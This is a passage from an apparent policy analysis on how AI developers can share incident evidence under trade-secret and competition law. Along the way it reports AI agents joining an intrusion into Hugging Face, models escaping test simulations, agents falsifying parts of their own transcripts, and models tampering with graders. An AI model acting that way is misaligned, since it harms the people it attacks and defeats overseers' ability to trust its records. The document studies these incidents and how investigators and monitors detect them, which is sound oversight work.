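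Customers could change the calculation more reliably, because they can require disclosure in their contracts. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler recommends that companies using AI agents check whether their agreements with model providers and testing firms require notice of incidents that start in a supplier's systems and reach their own. If large customers insisted on such terms, a developer that stayed silent would risk losing business, which would raise *k* even for some incidents that regulators never hear about. Under these clauses, however, the supplier would notify the affected customer, not rival developers. A customer that wanted its suppliers to learn from one another would have to ask for that separately.

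## Trade secrets: what an incident report can reveal

A developer that wants to share may still fear that a frank account of an incident will show competitors how it trains its models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both removed material from outsiders' reports for this reason. Their choices give some idea of how much an investigation needs to keep secret and how much it can safely publish.

### The legal test

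A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 applies this test to almost any business, scientific or technical information. The information must be valuable because other people who could profit from it do not know it and could not easily discover it by proper means. The EU directive of the same year sets a very similar test, but refers to people who normally deal with that kind of information rather than people who could profit from it. Nobody registers trade secrets, so a company may not learn whether it has one until a court decides.

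Neither law gives the owner a monopoly. A rival may use the same method if it discovers the method through its own research or by taking apart a product it lawfully bought.

Knowledge of what fails can also be a trade secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US state laws, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. This is a problem for incident investigations because a developer can legally withhold what other developers would most like to know, such as which badly designed reward wasted a month of its training.

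Trade secret law allows a developer to disclose its own secrets, but the developer has less freedom to disclose information that a supplier or customer gave it in confidence.

### Confidential disclosure and publication

A company can show a secret to outsiders without losing trade secret protection if they agree to keep it confidential. Such an agreement is one of the reasonable steps that courts look for, along with passwords, access lists and warnings on documents. But owners lose their property right in a secret when they disclose it to people who have no duty to protect it, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. Once a developer posts its reward design online, for example, any competitor may copy it.

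A confidentiality agreement works well for an accountant or a forensic specialist, but badly for a rival's engineer. Suppose an Anthropic engineer reads an OpenAI memo about a reward that caused problems, and six months later designs one that avoids them. The idea may have come from the memo, from the engineer's own experiments or from both, and the engineer may not know which. A US appeals court observed in 1980 that people find it very hard to suppress what they have learned, however good their intentions.

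OpenAI would struggle to prove a breach in such a case, and Anthropic might have to prove that its engineer had the idea independently. A cautious company may therefore prefer that its engineers never see a competitor's memo, even when the competitor offers it.

These difficulties help explain why Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, favours publication. Cotra was one of the METR researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents, but the views are her own. She says competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is very hard, both socially and legally. She also thinks these documents would be more useful to engineers at other companies if they were less vague. However, the details that would let an engineer copy a safety measure are often the ones its owner considers secret.

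### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report on the Hugging Face incident, except the general scope and terms of their work. The public version marks the important redactions, so readers can see what kinds of information OpenAI wanted to protect.

| What OpenAI removed | What readers got instead |
|---|---|
| All but thirty raw excerpts from chains of thought; the private report had over a hundred | Paraphrases of some of the others, in curly brackets |
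| Exact figures on the size of the experiments and the length of transcripts | "Tens of thousands" of agents; transcripts of "many millions" of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) |
| How much computing budget individual agents had left | Labels such as "large budget" |
| Part of the name one agent gave itself | The word "big" |
| Some of the background on how the main research model was trained and used | A statement that OpenAI did not intend the model for production |

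Even the agent's name could reveal such information. The agent had a much larger budget than its predecessor and apparently put a figure in its name, so OpenAI had to edit the name wherever it appeared.

OpenAI let the researchers publish the number of agents on the message board (about 1,200), the number that joined the attack (about 700) and the number of messages (over 70,000). These figures are embarrassing for the company, but a competitor could learn almost nothing from them about how to build a model.

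### Raw chains of thought

Investigators read a model's chain of thought because its actions alone often don't show what it was trying to do. Chains of thought are imperfect evidence, but without them Wijk and colleagues would have found it much harder to work out the agents' motive.

A rival could use the same text in two ways. One is to train its own model to imitate the reasoning. In *s1*, published in early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained an openly available model on just 1,000 questions, each with a chain of thought from a Google model. With a simple method for making it reason longer, the trained model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model at competition mathematics. A leading developer would gain less because its models already reason well, but it would still learn something from a large collection of a competitor's best transcripts.

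A rival could also look for signs of how the model was trained. The text might show how the model divides up a long task, what it expects a grader to check, or how it has learned to work with other agents.

Thirty short excerpts are of no practical use for training, and a hundred would hardly be better. OpenAI's limit therefore makes more sense as protection against the second danger, or as a general policy of publishing as little raw reasoning as possible. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 also left out some raw reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR lists "some longer reasoning trace extracts" among the redactions and says that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

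Anthropic, by contrast, published the transcript of the Claude Mythos 5 run in September so that others could build on its analysis. This counts in its favour, because outsiders can now check its account of the run that worried it most against the record. But this was only one of the seven runs in its four incidents, and a single transcript is of little use for training a rival model. To give the public what it showed Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI would have had to publish about 1,300 transcripts, which would be much more valuable to a competitor.

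Paraphrasing a model's raw text instead of quoting it works for most purposes. It fails when the exact words matter, for example when investigators disagree about whether a model believed it was in a simulation. It also fails when the original is unclear. Wijk and colleagues left out one passage because they were so unsure what the agent meant that a paraphrase would have suggested false precision. For another, they gave their best guess and warned that they might have misread the agent's plan. Readers could have judged both passages for themselves if the raw text had been available.

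It helps that the researchers, not OpenAI, chose which thirty excerpts to print. If a developer limits the number of excerpts and lets the investigator choose them, it keeps most of its text secret but can't hide the worst passages.

### Rewards and training data

Details of training are harder to replace because they may contain the cause of the incident. An investigator who suspects that training taught a model to cheat needs to know what was rewarded, which tasks could be passed by cheating, how often the model was trained on them, and whether its behaviour worsened during training. A competitor would want nearly all of this information too, because good training tasks are expensive to build and the choice and mixture of tasks can reflect years of experiments.

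The gap in the table about the research model's training did little harm to Wijk and colleagues' report, because they had agreed not to investigate how training produced the behaviour. A similar gap would do much more harm to an inquiry into root causes. However, an OpenAI researcher did point to the agents' training in collaboration, which could explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board. A competitor can use that information to test how its own collaborative agents respond to unauthorised instructions, without learning how OpenAI trains for collaboration.

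Anthropic searched for the origin of biased reasoning in Mythos 5 by examining its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding it. It also found that adding more alignment training reduced the problem. Rivals can test the effect of alignment training on their own models, but they have to trust Anthropic's findings about the transcripts because only Anthropic has them.

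A description of the defect is often the best substitute. If another developer read that "the grader accepted any answer that made the tests pass, and the model could edit the tests", they would know what to look for without learning the tasks or the rest of the reward. Developers could also exchange the broken tasks themselves, since discarded tasks have lost much of their commercial value. Neither method would work if the cause were the overall mixture of tasks, such as too many long tasks and too few that rewarded stopping. The investigator would then need to see the mixture, which is valuable information.

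### Model size and computing power

Incident investigators seldom need to know exactly how large a model is or how much computing power went into it. They do need some idea of scale. They might want to know whether an agent ran for an hour or a week, or whether a hundred or a hundred thousand copies ran at once. Rounded figures usually answer these questions. To a competitor, exact figures could reveal what a model costs to train and run, and how efficiently its maker uses its chips. (Costs may also be competitively sensitive information, which competition law treats separately.)

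Comparing developers requires rates of misconduct, and a rate can give away more than it seems to. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a developer reports misconduct in 1% of its runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 1.2%. The distance from the middle of such an interval to either end is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of runs. Here the distance is 0.002 and *p* is 0.01, so *n* is about 9,500. Anyone who remembers the formula can work out how many runs the developer made. Leaving out the interval hides the number, but readers then can't tell 3 cases in 300 from 30,000 in 3 million. A better solution is for every developer to take a random sample of the same size, perhaps 10,000 runs, and report the rate in the sample. Competitors then learn the size of the sample, which they knew already.

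Exact figures matter much more when the question is about the pace of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It was separate from the OpenAI investigation and did not concern an incident. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see, which includes the computing power used for training in each area, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

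Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

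The two engagements differ mainly because they addressed different questions. Wijk and colleagues could explain what the agents did without saying much about how OpenAI builds models. METR's question about Anthropic was largely about how the company builds models, so most of the evidence was itself secret. A joint investigation could publish a fairly complete account of events, but its report on training might look more like the one on Anthropic.

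### Showing evidence without handing it over

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's general approach to trade secrets. Anthropic won't publish details of its training or computing power, but it gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them report evidence and conclusions. There are several ways to arrange such access, and each leaves something outsiders can't check.

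**Summary statistics** reveal the least. A developer can say how many transcripts it searched and how many contained misconduct, but readers must trust both its definition of misconduct and its search. Automated searches make many mistakes. When Wijk and colleagues used a model to look for agents that had considered alerting a human, only three to six of the ten cases it returned were real.

**Reading on the developer's premises** lets investigators see the raw evidence without taking it away, but they may see only what the developer chose. Wijk and colleagues started their first visit to OpenAI with about 80 selected transcripts and had about 285 by the end of the second. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI used a much simpler search to supply 1,196 more, with some overlap. To test the larger set, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the message board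 and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

This was a good check, and other investigations should copy it. It worked because the message board was a second record of the same events. Where the developer's transcripts are the only record, visitors have no comparable way to find out what is missing. They also can't repeat their analysis later unless the developer invites them back.

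**Asking the developer to search its own data** is useful when outsiders aren't allowed any access to the systems. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when the agents took each action, so they asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions and compared them with their estimates. They took OpenAI's word for other facts, including that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. An investigator can test how thorough a developer's search is by secretly planting known examples in the data and counting how many the search finds. But this test can't detect a developer that searches properly and then withholds some of the results.

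**A restricted expert team** is a small group that may see both companies' secrets but may not pass them on. Similarly, when competitors sue each other in American courts, a judge can limit a sensitive document to outside lawyers and experts, and exclude anyone who helps make the company's competitive decisions. For an AI inquiry, the team might consist of academics, specialists from a nonprofit, and former employees who agree not to work on model training for a year or two. The team could check both companies' training data for the same defect and report only whether both sets contain it.

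Qualified investigators are hard to find because the people best able to recognise a subtle training fault usually train models for one of the competitors, which should disqualify them. Everyone outside the investigating team, including the engineers who have to fix the problem, must accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

METR already does some of this work. Four competing developers took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR says that, apart from the gaps marked in the report, none of them removed anything important to its conclusions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and most of METR's own staff cannot see information at the strictest level. This is a sensible way to protect a single developer's secrets, but a joint investigation would need at least a few people with access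 to both developers' secrets.

Anyone who holds several developers' secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through part of its systems it had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

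Confidential computing could reduce the number of people who need to see a developer's confidential material. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. It also produces a signed statement of which program it is running. Two developers could use such a machine to test one company's monitor on the other's transcripts and release only the number of incidents the monitor caught, so neither would see the other's material.

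Confidential computing exists, though mainly for other purposes. Irregular and Anthropic have published a white paper on using it to protect a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security, and better sharing of information about incidents second. The paper discloses that several of its contributors work for Irregular, which could profit from the recommendations. The experts wanted confidential computing to protect models from theft, so their ranking is only indirect support for using it in investigations. Confidential computing can't show that the transcripts a developer loaded were complete. Users also have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers keep finding ways around the protection.

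**Cryptographic proof** can remove the need for some of that trust. The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. If each developer published a hash of its transcripts soon after an incident, an investigator could check months later that nobody had changed them. This costs almost nothing, and developers could start now.

More ambitious methods would prove facts about the model itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes verifiable inference, which would let an auditor confirm that the model now running is the one outsiders evaluated. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights. A zero-knowledge proof could establish such a fact without revealing the weights, but these proofs are slow. In 2024, proving a single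 run of a model with 13 billion parameters (small by current standards) took about 15 minutes. An agent's transcript can contain thousands of such runs, so for now this method is impractical for most incidents.

Cryptography also can't show whether a record was true to begin with. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and estimate that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. A hash of one of those transcripts would prove only that nobody had changed it after it was hashed.

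### Secrets and embarrassments

Companies sometimes call information a trade secret because they fear it will make them look bad. The blood-testing company Theranos cited trade secrets when journalists asked how its machines worked, and the machines later turned out to be unreliable. A developer could make the same claim about evidence that its staff had ignored a warning.

The law does not clearly separate the harm of revealing a trade secret from the harm of bad publicity. The US act counts the value that others could obtain from a secret's disclosure as well as from its use, and a competitor can profit from the disclosure of a scandal. The EU directive's preamble refers broadly to harm to a company's business or financial interests, although the directive also protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. A US appeals court drew a clearer line in *Public Citizen v. FDA*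 (1983), a dispute over the release of safety data on lens implants, when it said that competitive harm did not include the effects of embarrassing publicity. The Supreme Court has since dropped the competitive-harm test from the public-records law at issue in that dispute, but the distinction is still useful to investigators.

One test of whether information is a trade secret is what a competitor would do with it. If the competitor could copy a reward design and save three months, that supports the claim of secrecy. If the competitor could only quote the information to customers, it is embarrassing but probably not a trade secret.

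According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A competitor probably could not have used that sentence to build a better model, but it mattered to the public because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

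There is an innocent explanation. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was a fair but incomplete summary of its best guess. Anthropic also seems to have eventually let the private wording become public, which a company determined to hide it would not have done.

Outsiders can't see the missing text, but they have reason to be suspicious if a developer publishes a figure when it is flattering and calls the same figure secret after an incident, or if it refuses even a rough paraphrase. OpenAI does fairly well by this measure. The thirty raw excerpts it allowed include one in which an agent recognises that the attack is outside its task and decides to continue because its peers are doing it. A company mainly concerned with its image would have removed that excerpt before removing the size of an agent's budget.

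Someone who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can judge much better whether the redactions protect trade secrets. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes a synopsis of the redactions for the public version. But METR usually states whether the missing material was important to its conclusions, not whether it was really a trade secret, so an unimportant passage could still have been removed only because it was embarrassing.

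In a lawsuit, a judge can settle a dispute over a trade secret claim by reading the document in private and requiring the company to explain specifically how disclosure would hurt it. Competing developers could appoint a neutral reader to do the same for a joint report. The reader would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak excuse for withholding information, and the developers would have to agree beforehand to accept the reader's decision.

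## Competition law: sharing facts and agreeing on conduct

A company can usually choose to disclose its own trade secrets. Competition law gives it less choice because that law protects customers, so two developers can't agree to waive it. A confidentiality agreement may even make matters worse. For example, if OpenAI told Anthropic in confidence when its next model would come out, Anthropic would have information that customers lacked.

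Developers can share most of the information a joint investigation needs with fairly little risk under competition law. The risk comes from a few commercial facts that tend to end up in incident reports, and even more from what the developers agree to do once they know what went wrong.

### Agreements between competitors in US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 US statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies agreed on something and that the agreement was unreasonable.

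A developer that decides alone to stop a dangerous test has not made an agreement with its rivals, even if they stop the next day. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint because it showed only that telephone companies had behaved alike.

Courts have two main ways of judging whether an agreement is reasonable. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal per se, so once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the companies' reasons for it don't matter. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition, the companies may then point to benefits for competition, and the court decides which outweighs the other. Most US antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, according to Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

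The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all enforce these rules. Private plaintiffs can usually claim three times their losses. Even if a developer has satisfied the Justice Department, its own customers may still sue.

### How courts treat exchanges of information

Companies can break Section 1 of the Sherman Act by exchanging information even if they never agree what to do with it. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes responded to one another's requests for the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. Each expected the same in return, but none had promised to charge a particular price. The Supreme Court still found a violation. A few large sellers dominated the market and their boxes were nearly identical, so a seller that knew its rival's price had little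 reason to go much lower.

The Court drew finer distinctions in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), in which makers of plasterboard had telephoned one another to check prices. It said that exchanging information doesn't always harm competition and can make a market more efficient, so judges should look at the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged. It remained very suspicious of exchanges of current prices.

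*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) shows how a court applies those questions. Fourteen oil companies had exchanged detailed pay figures through a consultant, and an employee alleged that they used the figures to hold salaries down. A lower court dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it despite the companies' use of a consultant. The appeals court asked whether the figures were current, how specific they were, and whether the public could see them. The companies had allegedly shared current pay and future pay budgets, sometimes combining figures from as few as three firms, and kept the results from their employees.

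By these standards, sharing information between AI developers looks risky because so few companies lead the market. Sharing the cause of an incident looks much less risky, because that information is technical, concerns the past, and doesn't help anyone set a price.

### The European rules

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits companies from entering into agreements or "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, so European authorities need less proof of an agreement than an American plaintiff does.

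If an arrangement has an anticompetitive object, the authorities don't have to show that it had any effect. This resembles the American per se rule, except that companies may still try to justify the arrangement under Article 101(3). They must show that it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

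Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, exchanging intended prices, or future product features that matter to consumers, will often count as a restriction by object. This can be so even if only one company discloses and the others just listen. The Commission presumes that a company that receives a rival's plans and stays in the market will take them into account, unless it clearly objects or reports the disclosure. So an engineer who hears a rival's launch date on a call about an incident should object at once and tell the company's lawyers.

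### The cybersecurity exemption

American companies once had similar worries about warning one another of cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint policy statement to reassure them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes the agencies' view that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The agencies reasoned that sharing technical details of a threat makes networks safer, and that such details are very different from prices and business plans.

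A policy statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so Congress followed it with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange signs of a cyber threat or defences against it, or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate such a threat. The act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

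The act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. It is unclear whether a further extension has kept it in force in December 2026, so a developer would need to check before relying on it. ArcaMax reports that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal, and that a draft House bill would extend the act through fiscal 2035. Even if the act has expired, it still applies to what companies did while it was in force, so any warnings that developers exchanged in July and August 2026 should keep their protection.

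The act covers only part of an AI investigation. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security of a system or its data. This includes agents breaking into Hugging Face, even though no human attacker directed them, but not a model that lies to a user or reasons recklessly without accessing a system it shouldn't. A model that tampers with its own grader is a borderline case.

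Sharing the root cause of a break-in is also a borderline case. Two developers that compared the training behind their models' attacks could argue that they were helping each other investigate a cybersecurity threat. They probably couldn't argue this if the same training flaw had only made their models cheat on homework-style tests.

### Withdrawn guidelines and a proposed exemption

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines for companies that wanted to work with competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 without offering a replacement, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained in May. They have since asked the public for comments on new guidelines, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described that work as still under way in July. The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement since then.

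The old guidelines would have given AI developers little certainty anyway. Felstead points out that they offered "safety zones" to companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, or to research partners that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. If most of the leading developers joined an investigation, they would struggle to meet either condition. But the guidelines did explain how the agencies would reason, which is useful to a lawyer who has to approve a meeting at short notice.

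On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion, senators from both parties introduced a bill to extend the cybersecurity approach to AI. The Law Reform Institute had been working on a draft since 2025. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would cover several dangers, including AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or switch it off, so it would apply to some misconduct that involves no cyberattack.

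The bill has separate rules for sharing information and for agreeing on conduct. Companies could exchange information or assistance in good faith, exclusively to deal with a covered risk, without telling anyone first. Before agreeing to delay or limit releases, training or testing, they would have to give the Justice Department written notice naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. In either case, the companies would have to prove their good faith in court. The department could still seek an injunction against an agreement made in good faith if it could show that it would probably increase the risks overall.

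AIP's science-policy bill tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the bill after its introduction. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Comparing the cause of a shared failure

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta meet to work out how their models escaped from Irregular's simulations. Each brings a timeline, the settings that left internet access open and the number of runs affected. A US court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the meeting would most likely lead each company to repair a fault. Felstead thinks incident sharing is unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration of this kind.

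A plaintiff could reply that developers also compete on safety, and that sharing their lessons weakens this competition. This argument has some merit, since the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model spend less on security when they share information. But each developer would still be free to make its models safer than the others', and a customer would have trouble showing that the exchange had harmed it.

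The German carmakers Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. In 2021 the European Commission found that they had used these meetings to agree not to clean it better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. AI developers could likewise compare faults and agree on a common log format, as long as they don't also agree not to outspend each other on containment.

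### A launch date in a postmortem

Suppose a developer writes in its postmortem that the misbehaving model was an early version of a product due in March. The developer may have included this only to show how urgent the repair is, but the information is commercially valuable to competitors. A rival that had planned to rush out its own model in February might decide to wait, or to keep its prices up until March.

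The rival might also spend the extra month on safety tests, which is one reason people who worry about a race between developers would like such plans to be less secret. But competition law exists largely to preserve the uncertainty that makes companies hurry and cut prices. Customers, who had no say, would get the February model later.

One accidental disclosure would not prove a conspiracy in an American court, but it would count against the developers if their launch dates later moved together. In Europe, disclosing a launch date with a list of features could be a restriction by object, and the recipient would have to distance itself from the disclosure. The 2015 act would not protect the disclosure, because it excludes information about future competitive plans. The 2026 bill excludes exchanges of price and cost information but doesn't mention competitive plans, so a developer might claim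 protection for disclosing a launch date that was relevant to the risk.

A model's release date is usually easy to leave out. Investigators need to know which version of the model misbehaved, how its makers trained it and whether other models share the defect. They can call it "model A" and describe it as in development. Anthropic did something similar in its July account, which referred to an internal research model without giving a release date.

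The date matters if the developer is about to release a model with the same defect. Even then, only the developer's own management and perhaps a regulator need to know, and an investigator can warn them without telling competitors.

### Agreeing to stop

Finally, suppose the investigators recommend that nobody run a certain kind of cybersecurity test until better containment is available, and that nobody release a model that hasn't passed the new version of the test. All the developers agree to comply.

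When developers share the cause of a failure, each can still choose its own response, and customers can switch to the company that responds best. If the developers agree on a response, customers lose that choice. An agreement to delay releases looks like a restriction of output, which courts usually condemn per se. An agreement to suspend a test is less clearly a restriction of output, because developers don't sell tests. But if a developer can't release a model without testing it, a plaintiff could argue that an agreement to suspend the test is also an agreement to delay the release.

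*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes it difficult for developers to defend an agreement to stop racing as a safety measure. An engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a court could not overrule it. Developers would be making a similar argument if they said they had agreed to stop racing because it made them careless.

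The developers would have some defenses. Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, or where companies must cooperate for a product to exist. American courts also tolerate restrictions that are reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. On that basis, the developers could probably agree to leave one test environment untouched for two weeks while investigators copied the evidence, but they would find it much harder to justify a six-month halt to releases.

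The competition-law risk depends largely on how the suspension comes about. Felstead assesses four versions of a coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. The table adapts them to a suspension recommended by investigators.

| How the developers come to stop | Agreement between developers? | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each reads the recommendation and decides alone | No | Low |
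| All sign a contract to stop | Yes | High, with a real chance of per se treatment |
| All promise in advance to obey the same investigator | Probably, even through separate contracts | High, though independent and objective criteria help |
| A law or regulation requires them to stop | No | None for obeying it |

Anthropic's halt to its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July carried little competition-law risk because it needed no rival's consent. OpenAI was free to do the same. But a developer that fears losing ground while it waits will find this unsatisfying, because an agreement would prevent that loss.

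Investigators can avoid much of the difficulty by recommending conditions for resuming tests instead of dates. If they recommend that tests of this kind have internet access only while someone is watching, each developer can adopt the rule when it chooses and resume as soon as it complies. Industries often set safety standards like this, but they can abuse them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit.

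Recommendations about suppliers need similar care. Investigators can report that a testing firm such as Irregular made a mistake, and each customer can then decide for itself whether to leave. If the customers decide together to drop the firm, it could accuse them of a boycott.

### The argument over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he cites the Hugging Face incident as one of his two main reasons. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI,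 SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Conversations about safety are mostly lawful already, though. The limits on progress are the hard part of his plan, and a waiver that covered only talking would not make them legal. It is also unclear who could grant a waiver. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they can't stop states or customers from suing, and an official's encouragement is not a defence by itself. Congress could create an exemption. Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, under which companies that join a voluntary agreement with presidential approval may get a defence against antitrust claims.

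OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the company need not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. For incident investigations, he is probably right. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and nobody appears to have sued them for it. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also thinks developers have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

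The case for new legislation rests mostly on companies' fear of antitrust law. Felstead argues that even unfounded fear can deter companies, because the cost of an antitrust investigation may exceed what a single developer gains by cooperating. Just Security reports that in off-the-record discussions, employees of leading developers often blame the lack of cooperation on their lawyers' antitrust worries. It also quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, who testified that members had not even discussed how to counter foreign companies that copy their models.

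This is decent evidence that lawyers are telling companies not to cooperate. It is weaker evidence that companies would cooperate much more if their lawyers approved, since legal advice is also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to share. The people making the case are not neutral either. The Just Security article discloses that its writers developed a legislative proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

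Officials in Washington have been unsympathetic to AI companies' requests for an antitrust exemption. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley as saying there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

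These critics mainly object to letting companies slow down together. By the time Law360 published *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations. A separate request to compare logs after an accident might meet less opposition.

#### The subscribers' lawsuit

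Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They say a slower industry makes their subscriptions less valuable.

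According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to an arrangement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They trace the alleged coordination to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement calling on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

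The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. *Twombly* requires more than similar behaviour, and four executives praising the same idea on the same day does not clearly show that they promised one another anything. Conditional promises are riskier than praise because a rival could accept one, which would bring the two companies much closer to a contract. Anthropic, for example, wrote in an essay quoted by Lawfare that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

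The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims yet. They concern the pace of development, not the exchange of evidence about incidents, so a victory for the subscribers would not necessarily make joint investigations illegal, though it would probably make the developers' lawyers more nervous about the meetings.

#### The Chamber of Commerce's experts

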